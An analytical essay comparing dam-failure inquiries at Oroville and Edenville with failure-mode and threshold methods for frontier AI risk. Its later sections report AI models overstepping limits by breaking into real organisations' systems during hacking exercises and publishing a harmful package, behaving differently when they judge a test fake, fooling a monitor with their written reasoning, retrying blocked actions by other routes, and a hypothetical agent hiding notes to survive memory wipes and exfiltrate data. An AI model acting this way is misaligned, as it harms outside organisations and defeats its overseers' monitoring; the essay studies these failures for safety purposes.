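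The eight reports by independent consultants didn't correct the mistake. The consultants concentrated on what had changed since the previous report, and the forensic team found that the consultants had copied some passages. Hendron and colleagues conclude that at least some of the consultants never read the original geological reports for the spillway. They consider this a breach of FERC's guidelines, which already called for consultants to check whether the summaries they relied on were accurate. The forensic team is more forgiving. It found the federal and state rules ambiguous about how thorough a five-yearly review should be, and thought owners had paid for less than a full review.

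### What the 2014 team ruled out

The 33 members of the 2014 failure mode team spent about two weeks on Oroville alone and considered 51 candidate failure modes. One very experienced engineer told investigators that the exercise was as thorough as any he had joined.

The team listed both of the failures that began three years later. In one, uplift or another force would strip the concrete from the chute and expose the rock to erosion. In the other, water going over the emergency spillway would erode the hillside back to the reservoir. The team ruled out both because it believed the rock was too hard to erode as far as the gates or the sill and release the reservoir. Under the procedure, a failure mode that did not release the reservoir hardly counted.

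The team also thought the chute was in good condition. It apparently mistook patches from 2013 for ones from 2009, and so believed they had lasted well. It considered only hillside erosion that started at the river, about three-quarters of a mile from the sill, not erosion that started partway up.

These beliefs affected the rest of the analysis. The team did not count the use of the emergency spillway as a failure, since the spillway would be working as designed. It then relied on the spillway's large capacity to rule out other failure modes, such as jammed gates. Many of its conclusions therefore depended on a hillside that had never been tested with flowing water.

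The geologist who wrote the 2005 memo served on the 2014 team, as he had on the 2004 and 2009 teams, and his colleagues respected him and deferred to him about the rock. The team had geological maps that showed weathered rock where the chute later broke, but apparently didn't have the borehole records from the hillside. None of its members specialised in spillways. The department's staff relied on the outside consultants to spot problems, and the consultants relied on the staff for the geology.

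### Where the two Oroville inquiries differ

The water destroyed the spot where the chute first broke, so nobody can be sure how the failure began. Hendron and colleagues think water draining through the cracks slowly carried soil away for 50 years, until part of the slab sank by perhaps a few inches. In their account, the flow then struck the exposed edge of the next section and forced water underneath it. They call this at least as plausible as uplift alone. The Independent Forensic Team considers sinking less likely, because the failure was sudden and loud, and gravel left behind in the soil would have kept any hollows shallow. But it accepts that a small amount of local sinking may have contributed.

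The difference between the two accounts matters most for monitoring. If the soil washed out over decades, the drains must have carried it, and regularly measuring how much water came out and how muddy it was might have given a warning, though Hendron and colleagues admit that such a trend would have been hard to interpret. A sudden uplift through a worn patch would have given inspectors less to notice. On either account, a slab with thicker concrete and longer anchors, on properly cleaned rock, would have been much safer.

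The inquiries also differ on the role of the original board of consultants. Hendron's panel names three root causes, all changes made during construction in 1966: crews left soil under the chute, set short anchors in that soil, and installed larger drainpipes that thinned the slab. The panel says the board recommended the larger pipes, which were six inches across instead of four. The forensic team's main report lists the pipes among the decisions made during construction and does not single out the board. It is unclear from the surviving record whether the board recommended them, because the department could not find the minutes of the April 1966 meeting at which the board discussed the weathered rock. A photograph from February 1966 shows the board members standing on such rock, about 200 feet from where the chute later broke. If Hendron's panel is right, these outside reviewers saw the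 weathered rock and then recommended a change that weakened the slab above it.

### Edenville, May 2020

Edenville Dam dates from the 1920s, and its roughly 6,000 feet of earth embankments held back Wixom Lake. Its last owner, Boyce Hydro, had three other dams on the same river. John France also led the inquiry into the Edenville failure. *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams* (France, Alvi and colleagues, 2022) describes a decades-long dispute over floods.

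Engineers had known since 1978 that Edenville's spillways could not pass the probable maximum flood. FERC pressed the dam's successive owners to enlarge them, but the work would have cost $5 million to $10 million, more than electricity sales could cover. The lake raised the value of nearby houses and brought in taxes for the counties, yet neither the residents nor the counties had to pay for the dam. FERC had few useful ways to make the owner do the work. It could not order the owner to remove the dam except in an emergency, and its other penalties would have reduced the income the owner needed to pay for the enlargement.

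In September 2018 FERC revoked the licence. This ended power generation but left the lake and the danger in place. Responsibility passed to Michigan's environment department, which, unlike FERC, could order an owner to breach a dam and drain the lake. The department had been in charge for only 20 months and was still evaluating the dam when it failed. A local public body was preparing to buy all four dams and pay for improvements, but the flood came before the sale.

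The rain of 17 to 19 May was heavy but not extreme, with a storm of that size expected once in 25 to 50 years. But the ground was saturated and partly frozen, so about 35% of the rain ran off, compared with 12% in a larger storm in 1986. This caused a flood of a size expected once in 100 to 200 years. The lake rose about three feet above its previous record, set in 1929, and came within about a foot and a half of the crest. At about 5:35 p.m. on 19 May, a section of the eastern embankment gave way while a resident filmed it. The downstream part slid out in less than ten seconds, and the rest followed moments later. The flood then overtopped and destroyed Sanford Dam, the next one downstream.

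Nobody died when Edenville Dam failed. Midland County's emergency manager had disliked the reports she was getting from the dam's operator and had begun evacuations the night before, although on one reading the dam's emergency plan called for her to wait until the dam failed.

### How wet sand loses its strength

France and colleagues conclude that the embankment failed by static liquefaction, a sudden loss of strength in loose, wet sand without an earthquake. Sand resists sliding through friction between its grains, and water pressure in the gaps reduces that friction by pushing the grains apart. The strength is

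(σ − u) × tan φ

where σ is the pressure from the weight above, u the water pressure and φ the sand's friction angle. Suppose σ is 100 kilopascals, u is 30 and tan φ is 0.6. The strength is 42 kilopascals, and a slope that needs 35 will stand. If a small disturbance makes loose grains settle closer together, they squeeze the water between them. When the water can't escape fast enough, u may jump to 80, and the strength drops to 12. The slope then flows.

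The video is strong evidence for this explanation. A slope that weakens gradually tends to slump, come to rest and slump again. The soil at Edenville accelerated so fast that it must have lost most of its strength almost at once. Laboratory tests on sand from the remains of the embankment showed the same sudden loss. The investigators could not identify the exact trigger, but the record lake level almost certainly contributed.

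Mine waste specialists had paid more attention to static liquefaction since several tailings dams failed. But water dam engineers usually assumed that, outside an earthquake, water would move through sand too freely to build up the pressure that causes liquefaction.

### The missing and mistaken analyses

The original specification for Edenville called for compacted soil, but the builders left much of the sand loose. Later borings consistently showed this, yet engineers kept believing the soil was compacted until 2005, when a failure mode team looked at photographs of the construction.

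Over the dam's life, engineers analysed the stability of only two cross-sections. They chose both because of specific concerns there, and neither was in the eastern embankment, where the outer slope was steep and the dam eventually failed. An ordinary stability analysis of this slope would not have predicted liquefaction, but France and colleagues calculate that it would have shown a factor of safety well below the recommended one. The usual remedy is to flatten the slope or pile more soil against its foot, which the owners could have afforded and had already done elsewhere on the dam. This would very likely have prevented the failure, even if nobody had recognised the danger of liquefaction.

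The spillway calculations assumed that the gates could open at least ten feet, but the hoists normally lifted them only about seven. Opening them fully in May 2020 would have kept the lake about a foot lower, but the investigators are unsure whether that would have prevented the failure. The spillways could pass a flood of about the size expected once in 200 years, which the 2005 team listed as a reason why overtopping was *less* likely. Over 50 years, a dam with that capacity has a 22% chance of facing a larger flood.

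FERC's concern about spillway capacity was relevant to the failure. A larger spillway would have kept the lake lower and almost certainly prevented the failure that year, although the weak slope would have remained a danger in later floods. But the owners could not pay for protection against the largest possible flood, and the argument over it drew attention away from smaller floods and cheaper improvements. France and colleagues suggest that owners in this position should enlarge spillways in stages.

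### Bad method or bad application?

The Oroville team identified the failure modes but dismissed them, while nobody at Edenville seems to have considered static liquefaction, the failure mode that destroyed the dam. A better-informed team at Oroville could have reached the right answer with the same procedure. At Edenville, a team could have worked carefully through every failure mode familiar to water dam engineers and still missed static liquefaction, because someone would have had to bring the idea from mining.

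The method's narrow definition of failure was partly to blame at Oroville. In a memo written after the incident, which the Independent Forensic Team quotes, the Army Corps of Engineers concluded that a Corps team using its own, more quantitative method would probably have identified both failures but rated the risk as small. The forensic team thinks that the Bureau of Reclamation's full review, which goes back to the original design and construction records, would probably have found the erodible rock. Both opinions were formed in hindsight. If both are right, reading the borehole records would have helped more than a better calculation of risk.

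Most of the other faults arose because engineers did not apply methods they already had. They could have compared the borehole data at Oroville with the 2005 memo and analysed the steepest slopes at Edenville.

Finding the problem might not have been enough, though. Even if the 2014 team had asked for more study of the spillways, the forensic team doubts that the department would have finished it before 2017, because the department considered other work more urgent. At Edenville, everyone involved knew that the spillways were too small, but there wasn't enough money, and no regulator had both the power to drain the lake and enough knowledge of the dam to justify doing so.

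### What changed, and has it helped?

After Oroville, FERC and California's dam regulator made owners review their concrete chute spillways. The forensic team warned against overlooking unlined emergency spillways, many of which have never carried water. FERC's new rule, which requires deeper reviews, took effect in April 2022 but applies to only a small share of American dams. Most state regulators still rely heavily on visual inspections. France and colleagues recommend that states also require full reviews of high-hazard dams. They want every regulator to have the power to order a dam breached and the money to carry that out, and they want water dam engineers to develop a way to screen for static liquefaction.

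It is too early to tell from the failure record whether the federal reforms work. If each of the roughly 750 developments under FERC's rule had a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing in a given year, the chance of no failures between April 2022 and the end of 2026 would be about 70% even if the rule had achieved nothing. Owners also have until 2038 to finish their first full reviews. A quicker test would be to count how many serious errors reviewers find in earlier reports, and how many of those errors the owners correct.

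There is some direct evidence that one safeguard at Edenville, practising the emergency plan, helped. Local officials held an exercise in 2019, drew up evacuation routes and procedures as a result, and gave the exercise part of the credit for the orderly evacuation.

### Learning only from failures

Investigators work backwards from a dam that has failed, so they can find out how a weakness got past the reviewers but not how often reviewers catch such weaknesses. Engineers had strengthened other slopes at Edenville before 2020, and if that work prevented an earlier breach, no inquiry recorded it.

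This makes it hard to tell which of the many faults an inquiry finds matter. The Independent Forensic Team describes the department as overconfident, short of specialists and too reliant on its regulators, but says that much of this was typical of large dam owners. Regulators ranked the department near the middle. If 80% of owners whose dams failed were complacent, but so were 80% of other owners, complacent owners' dams would fail no more often than anyone else's. An inquiry into one failure can't establish how common complacency is among owners whose dams haven't failed.

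The forensic team compared Oroville's spillway chute with the designs of 110 others from about the same period. Only about 8% had drains that stuck up into the slab, and none had drains that took up as much of the slab's thickness as Oroville's. In most other respects, Oroville's design was near the middle of the range or somewhat below it. The drains therefore explain the chute's failure better than the faults Oroville shared with many dams still in service.

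Hindsight also makes the 2014 team look worse. Its members had 51 candidates to consider, and a reader of the inquiry already knows which ones to worry about. The forensic team says it tried to guard against this bias. It is fairer to blame the 2014 team for not checking the evidence about the rock than for failing to foresee the events of February 2017.

The Oroville and Edenville investigations both recommend regular reviews of the original records. France and his colleague Irfan Alvi worked on both, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams. FERC's panel had different members and also found that reviewers had relied too much on old summaries, which better supports the recommendation.

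Hendron and colleagues recommended that a standing board re-examine five to ten recently completed safety reports on high-hazard dams each year. This could reduce the selection problem. If FERC chose some of the reports at random and the board checked the original boreholes and calculations, the board could estimate how often reviewers miss a serious weakness at a dam that is still standing.

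## Can failure-mode analysis and its probabilities be applied to frontier AI?

Failure mode analysis proved inadequate at Oroville and Edenville, even though engineers had decades of records and could calculate much of how water and soil behave. AI developers have far fewer records and can calculate much less about how their models behave. However, they can put a model in the same situation hundreds of times and count how often each behavior occurs, which engineers cannot do with a dam.

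### How AI models differ from dams

A dam team can compare its total estimated probability of failure with the failure rate of thousands of similar dams, and so notice when its estimates are several times too high. AI developers have no such rate for catastrophes. The lack of data is most severe for biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of breach reports, while the base rate of sophisticated modern biological attacks is effectively zero. Experts on biological weapons have to reason about attacks that have never happened, and they have no record that would expose a mistake they all shared.

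Engineers can also rule out a failure mode because it is physically impossible. Nobody has equations that predict an AI model's behaviour from its training, so a developer has to argue instead that the model isn't capable of some harm, and the next version may be capable of it. The difference is one of degree, since engineers have no agreed physical model of internal erosion either. But they know that erosion needs flowing water and somewhere for the soil to go, and they can check a dam for both.

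People who want to misuse a model search for its weakest part, unlike a flood acting on a dam. FERC's procedure leaves out deliberate attacks. Suppose a safeguard lets through one harmful request in 1,000. Someone who can make 5,000 independent attempts has a 99% chance of getting past it at least once, and someone who learns from each refusal will need fewer attempts. A probability for that branch of an event tree means little unless the team also states who is attacking and how many times they can try.

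A model may also recognise a test and behave better in order to pass, or worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. When Anthropic simulated hacking exercises in 2026, its models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had described the situation as fake in some way. Because the situation was in fact simulated, it is hard to say what they would have done in a real one.

All copies of a model have learned the same behaviour, so one copy's mistake is likely to recur in others. A developer who has one copy check another's work and multiplies their error rates wrongly treats their errors as independent, like an engineer who forgets that two spillway gates share a power supply.

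Finally, a dam team can refine its analysis for decades, but an AI developer may replace a model within months, and the new model isn't necessarily safer at every step. Anthropic replayed decision points from real incidents with several models. At one point, the newer Opus 5 held back every time, while the older Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time. At another, Opus 5 almost never held back, while Mythos 5 held back about 38% of the time. An analyst who updated the old event tree by lowering the failure probability at every branch would have been wrong about the second point.

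### How many clean tests would be enough?

Cheap testing might seem to make up for the missing record. If each test has a probability p of failure, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough clean tests to bring this chance down to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,000 if one test fails. Developers can run that many, but the calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that they match the conditions of real use, and that somebody would notice a failure. AI tests seldom meet all three assumptions.

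Suppose the 30,000 tests are 300 tasks, each run 100 times. If the model does much the same thing on every run of a task, the tester learns little from the repeats. If it behaves identically on every run, the 30,000 tests count as only 300, and the result supports only a failure rate below 1 in 100.

Real conditions are even harder to reproduce, because the tester has to know what they are. In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of hacking exercises in which its models could have reached the internet, and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). If those runs had been independent trials, six failures would support a failure rate below about 1 in 12,000 with 95% confidence, which would meet a target of 1 in 10,000.

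That average understates the risk in the situations that matter. When Anthropic later simulated an exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The rate of break-ins in ordinary use should be lower, because the 82% includes other acts, such as faking an identity, and the automated tester was trying to provoke them. But even a tenth of that figure would be nearly 2,000 times the rate in the 141,006 runs. The rate that applies in practice depends on how often real tasks are impossible and have poorly marked boundaries, which Anthropic doesn't know.

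The July search also missed a set of records in which a fourth incident was found in August. If testers notice only half of all failures, they need 60,000 tests with no observed failures instead of 30,000.

A failure rate per test is also different from a failure rate per year. A dam with a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing each year will probably not fail in the lifetime of anyone now living below it. A model that did a million tasks a day, with the same chance of failure on each, would fail about 100 times a day. For catastrophic failures, the tolerable rate per task would have to be far lower, and demonstrating it would take far more tests without a failure.

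### Looking for hazards in the whole system

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation and other hazardous industries, is meant to find dangerous sequences that an event tree would leave out because nobody thought of them. Analysts start with the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could cause them. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system, including the commands that pass down and the information that comes back. For each command, they ask whether harm could result from not giving it, giving it, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continuing it too long or stopping it too soon. Finally, they work out how each harmful case could come about.

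Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied this to a published sketch of a safety case. In the sketch, an AI agent does research inside an AI company and might try to smuggle out the company's code, while other models and a human auditor check its work. Mylius took a list of 18 hazards, concentrated on one, the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders, and followed up four unsafe commands:

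- The developers shut the agent down too late after an attempt to take data.
- The system orders a wipe of the agent's memory between tasks, but the wipe doesn't work.
- The system asks the human auditor to check suspicious work, and the auditor passes it as safe.
- The agent leaves information for itself in the company's files, where it survives the wipe.

In the last of these, the memory wipe works as designed, so a team that only examined how each part could break on its own might well miss this failure.

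Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. This is plausible, but the demonstration is weak evidence for it because no second team analysed the same system with a different method. Mylius also assumed that an earlier exercise had listed the hazards, so somebody still had to think of those. A Google trial that Mylius cites is stronger evidence for the method in general. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an online service, and correcting these beforehand would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

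STPA produces no probabilities. Neither does *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), which sets out step-by-step pathways for six kinds of catastrophe, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and a gradual loss of human control. The pathways help show where someone could intervene. But they describe types of risk rather than a particular model and its safeguards, so a developer would have to adapt them, much as a dam team has to adapt a typical event tree to its own dam.

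### Putting numbers on the steps

The fullest attempt at a dam-style calculation concerns criminals and governments who use AI for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by a state. In each one, the expected damage per year is

N × A × P × D

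where N is the number of attackers, A the attempts each makes in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D the damage if it does. P is the product of the chances of completing each step given the step before, as in a dam's event tree. Separating N and A from P deals with part of the problem of adversaries, since AI can increase the number of attacks as well as their success.

Murray and colleagues first used crime statistics, case studies and a specialist's advice to estimate every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They then asked experts how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task from one of two standard hacking tests. This approach partly helps with the rapid replacement of models, because a developer can enter a new model's test score without assembling the experts again. It stops working once models can solve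 every task in the tests. The tests also don't measure some of the skills used in attacks, such as deceiving people.

Only nine of the 43 invited experts took part, and they covered only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small companies. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, with a range and a reason for each, then discuss them in a workshop and answer again. The process took weeks or months.

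The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of completing a step. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the test tasks got harder, so it was greatest for the most capable models. This difference is partly mathematical, because a probability can't exceed 1 but the number of attackers has no such limit. Some experts also made simple mistakes. One estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

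Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as they should if they knew those answers were unusual. The correlation averaged 0.38, and varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This measures consistency with the group rather than accuracy, which the study did not test with seed questions.

For the other eight attacks, the researchers used a language model playing five different experts. On the ransomware attack, where they could compare it with human experts, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. Once the probabilities and quantities were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the added risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. In the risk models, the AI of October 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine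 attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which is sound advice given how far the two sets of estimates could differ.

Their arithmetic was better than the dam agencies' in one respect. They took every factor in each simulated run from the same expert, which avoids the false spread that comes from mixing different experts' answers at random.

The steps are harder to estimate when the danger comes from the model itself. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) asked experts how much a scheming AI could raise the chance that a person makes a decision that undermines human control. The average answer was about 20 to 30 percentage points, but they disagreed substantially within each of the five scenarios. These estimates cover only one branch of a tree, and few people have seen the event they describe.

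A team also cannot check the total probability from its event tree against expert opinion about the final outcome, because that opinion varies too widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of 1,321 AI researchers' estimates ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5%. Almost any event tree would give a total within that range. Language models' estimates were much closer together, mostly between 3.5% and 15.8%, but models trained on much of the same text can easily share an error.

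A larger panel reduces the effect of individual errors, but its average estimate can still be wrong. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the probabilities of different levels of harm over five years, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. No one can check whether their average is right until the five years have passed.

### The 2026 test incidents as a failure mode

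Four of Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises with fictional targets. Anthropic described three of the incidents in July 2026, then added the fourth and revised the explanation in a longer assessment in September. Four of the seven runs involved were by Opus 4.7, which mistook the same real company for its target each time.

A dam team would write the failure as a story in which every step happens:

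*An outside company builds an exercise in which the model must break into a fictional firm and find a hidden piece of information. A mistake in the setup leaves the test connected to the internet, and nobody checks before the run. The prompt states that the model has no internet access but doesn't say which systems are off limits. The intended target shuts down or resists every attack. The model searches further and reaches systems outside the test. It sees signs that they belong to a real organisation, and decides that they are simulated or that it has permission to attack them. The developer has turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking, and no live monitor stops the run. The model works for hours, enters the real system and takes data. The organisation doesn't notice. The developer finds out when it searches old records.*

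Mythos 5 left the exercise early, apparently following a clue in it, and published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. A dam team would list this as a separate failure mode, because a working target would not have prevented it.

The table lists evidence for and against the main steps, using Anthropic's findings.

| Step | Makes it more likely | Makes it less likely |
|---|---|---|
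| The test is open to the internet | One partner built all four exercises, and nobody confirmed that they were sealed | Most of Anthropic's hacking tests had no connection |
| The model looks beyond its target | Two targets had become unreachable, and no prompt set limits | When replays offered a penalty-free way to quit, one model always took it soon after losing its target |
| It treats a real system as fair game | Mythos 5 clearly read the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions, but fresh copies judged 79% of the same evidence real | A plain statement that a system was live stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route |
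| Nobody intervenes | Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of such runs, afterwards | The safeguards on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it tested |
| The model carries on | Opus 4.7 recognised a real company in all four runs and continued | An internal research model stopped when it recognised one |

The model in the last entry may have stopped by luck. Anthropic pointed out in July that this model, its most recent at the time, had stopped by itself, which looked reassuring. But when researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

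Anthropic had also called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models wrote that they believed the targets were simulated. It later concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on those statements. In one experiment, researchers edited the record to make the internet look more real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote, just before committing to publish its package, that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, it should have gone ahead less often once it had doubts.

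Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. In replays it acted against the real site about 69% of the time. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a direct instruction cut it to zero. A measure that stops one model may have little effect on another, so "The model treats a real system as fair game" is too vague as a single step.

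The missed intervention shows how wrong the usual multiplication of probabilities could be. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution, because the monitor caught the internal research model only because that model wrote down the harm it had done.

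Suppose a team had estimated a 10% chance that the model mistakes a real system for a simulated one and a 10% chance that the monitor misses an attack. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 1%. But if the monitor misses 90% of attacks in which the model has reasoned its way into that mistake, the chance of both is 9%. The false statement in the prompt may also have encouraged the model's error, in which case the first and third steps aren't independent either.

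Anthropic could measure some branch probabilities directly. When researchers replayed Mythos 5's harmful actions with a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before the action and 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. These are conditional probabilities, each tied to a known history. Dam engineers cannot measure them this way because they cannot repeatedly refill a dam like Teton and watch whether it fails. However, the results apply only to one model at a few moments in one run, after it had already gone wrong, and the replays could not perfectly reproduce the original environment.

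A similar case needs its own entry because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Checking that the test was sealed would have prevented the four earlier incidents but not this one.

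### The story carries over better than the probability

A failure mode team might have written that story before 2026, although this is easier to see in hindsight. Anthropic's earlier reports had already described milder forms of both faults, biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a task. But the company had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within bounds. The Oroville team had listed its failure modes and dismissed them, whereas here the combination seems to have been missing from the tests. A facilitator might have found it by asking what would happen if the test were open to the internet, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company was relying largely on that one layer of defence.

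The story is useful even to a team that can't estimate any of its probabilities, because each step suggests something to check. Anthropic now asks testing partners to confirm before every evaluation that the test is sealed, and to make sure the exercise can be solved. Prompts must state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the setup, which may be false. A monitor must watch the run live and end it if the model goes out of bounds. These rules follow the story almost step by step, and writing them didn't require an estimate of how likely a break-in was.

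AI developers can also adopt the practice of writing down why a failure mode was ruled out, and they may need it more than dam owners do. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer. If each reviewer had to record the evidence for a dismissal, a colleague could check it.

A larger decision, which version of Mythos 5 to release, had a similar history. Anthropic trained one version partly on tasks that taught it to accept failure instead of breaking rules, and another without those tasks. It released the second because staff found it more usable, there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy, and the difference in safety tests was within normal variation. These reasons were specific enough to test, so Anthropic could run later experiments that made it reasonably confident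 that leaving the tasks out had been a mistake.

These records would need more frequent review than a dam's. A finding that the rock is too hard to erode should hold for decades if it was correct, but a finding that a model can't do something may be false of the next release. Few developers would repeat an exercise as long as Oroville's for every model. They could start by rechecking the failure modes they had ruled out because an earlier model lacked the ability. Mylius suggests that language models could also do more of the analysis if the method is systematic, though people would have to watch for blind spots that the model doing the analysis shares with the model under study.

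Multiplying probabilities is the part of failure-mode analysis that applies least well to frontier AI. It is most defensible for ordinary cybercrime, which leaves records, and for components that developers can test many times under known conditions, such as a check that a test environment is sealed.

Even there, the parts may not stay independent once the model reacts to them. In a small number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying a similar action another way. An event tree in which a better block halves the risk would then overstate the reduction, because the model would retry some of the blocked attempts along another branch.

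When a failure chain depends on the model's own aims and judgement, the probability estimates for its steps are too inaccurate to multiply safely. If each of five estimates is wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 243. A dam team whose answer was 243 times too high would probably notice, because its dam would appear likely to fail within a lifetime while thousands of similar dams stood. An AI team can't make this check because it has no such population of comparable models.

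## Could AI models be classed by possible harm and held to a risk limit?

AI developers who can't reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophe can still class their models by the harm a failure would do, as regulators do with dams. But developers mostly class models by ability.

### What counts, and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model with "High" ability would make an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping people with basic training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases such a model. A model with "Critical" ability would create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. Staff run automated tests and, where they need more evidence, slower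 studies that may involve outside experts.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for systems with enough access and skill to commit serious sabotage, and one for automated research. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every developer should do. It doesn't promise to follow the second list if other developers don't, because it fears that if a careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

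European lawmakers chose something easier to measure. As Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the EU AI Act classes a general-purpose model as a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb puts the total at

6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D the number of word fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion values and 15 trillion fragments comes to 9 × 10²⁴, just under the line. Two trillion more fragments would take it over.

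The EU's computation threshold works much like FERC's rule that dams above 10 metres need independent inspections. Height and computation are both easy to check early, but both are poor measures of danger. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that better algorithms may produce a dangerous model with less computation, while many large models may be harmless. To address this problem, FERC also covers any smaller licensed project whose failure would probably kill someone. The European Commission can likewise add a model below the threshold.

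| Scheme | What counts | What a higher class requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dam hazard class | Harm if the dam fails | Usually a larger spillway, an emergency plan and more inspections | The regulator |
| OpenAI | Ability in three fields | Safeguards before release, or during development | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| Anthropic | Ability to help with weapons, commit sabotage or automate research | Safeguards against misuse and theft, and a published risk analysis | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
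| Google DeepMind | Ability to cause severe harm | A safety case before external release | An internal governance body |
| EU AI Act | Computation used in training | Risk assessment, security and incident reports | A calculation, with exceptions for the Commission to judge |

### Two verdicts on biology

Anthropic's lower biology threshold covers known kinds of weapon. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use one that could do catastrophic damage. The higher threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if it can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The comparison is with a world that has only the AI models of 2023, so a developer can't discount a new model's risk because last year's model was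 nearly as good.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it decided that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would give advance notice of a sudden jump in ability.

At the lower threshold, Anthropic must maintain filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass them, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model. At the higher one, it would have to extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share its findings with policymakers. Anthropic recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which a developer should be able to argue strongly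 that even a well-funded team could not reliably get past the safeguards or steal the model. The November verdict therefore changed Anthropic's own duties less than the gap between the two thresholds might suggest.

Anthropic had also revised the higher threshold in May to better match the danger it had in mind, according to its log of policy changes. The revision may well have improved the threshold, but a dam owner can't redefine "high-hazard" six months before somebody classifies its dam.

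OpenAI had a harder case in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a coming model, Astra. Its framework called for halting further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused the internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It was also rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September.

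Failing to rule out an ability does not show that the model has it, and OpenAI did add protections. According to its safety overview, these include monitoring everything the model does and requiring it to pass a test of its behaviour before internal use. But OpenAI was revising the rule at the same time as it had to interpret it.

### Assuming that the dam fails

Engineers assign a dam's hazard class by assuming that the dam fails, and they can measure whether the reservoir holds enough water to drown people. Capability thresholds for AI concern the equivalent of the water, which is a model's ability to cause harm. Developers assess that ability with tests that may miss something. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, since better tools and prompts may later get more out of the same model.

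The tests rest partly on the dam engineer's assumption of failure. OpenAI measures ability on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, which amounts to assuming that this safeguard has already failed. A developer therefore can't lower a model's class by showing that it refuses such requests, just as an owner can't lower a dam's class by showing that its concrete is sound.

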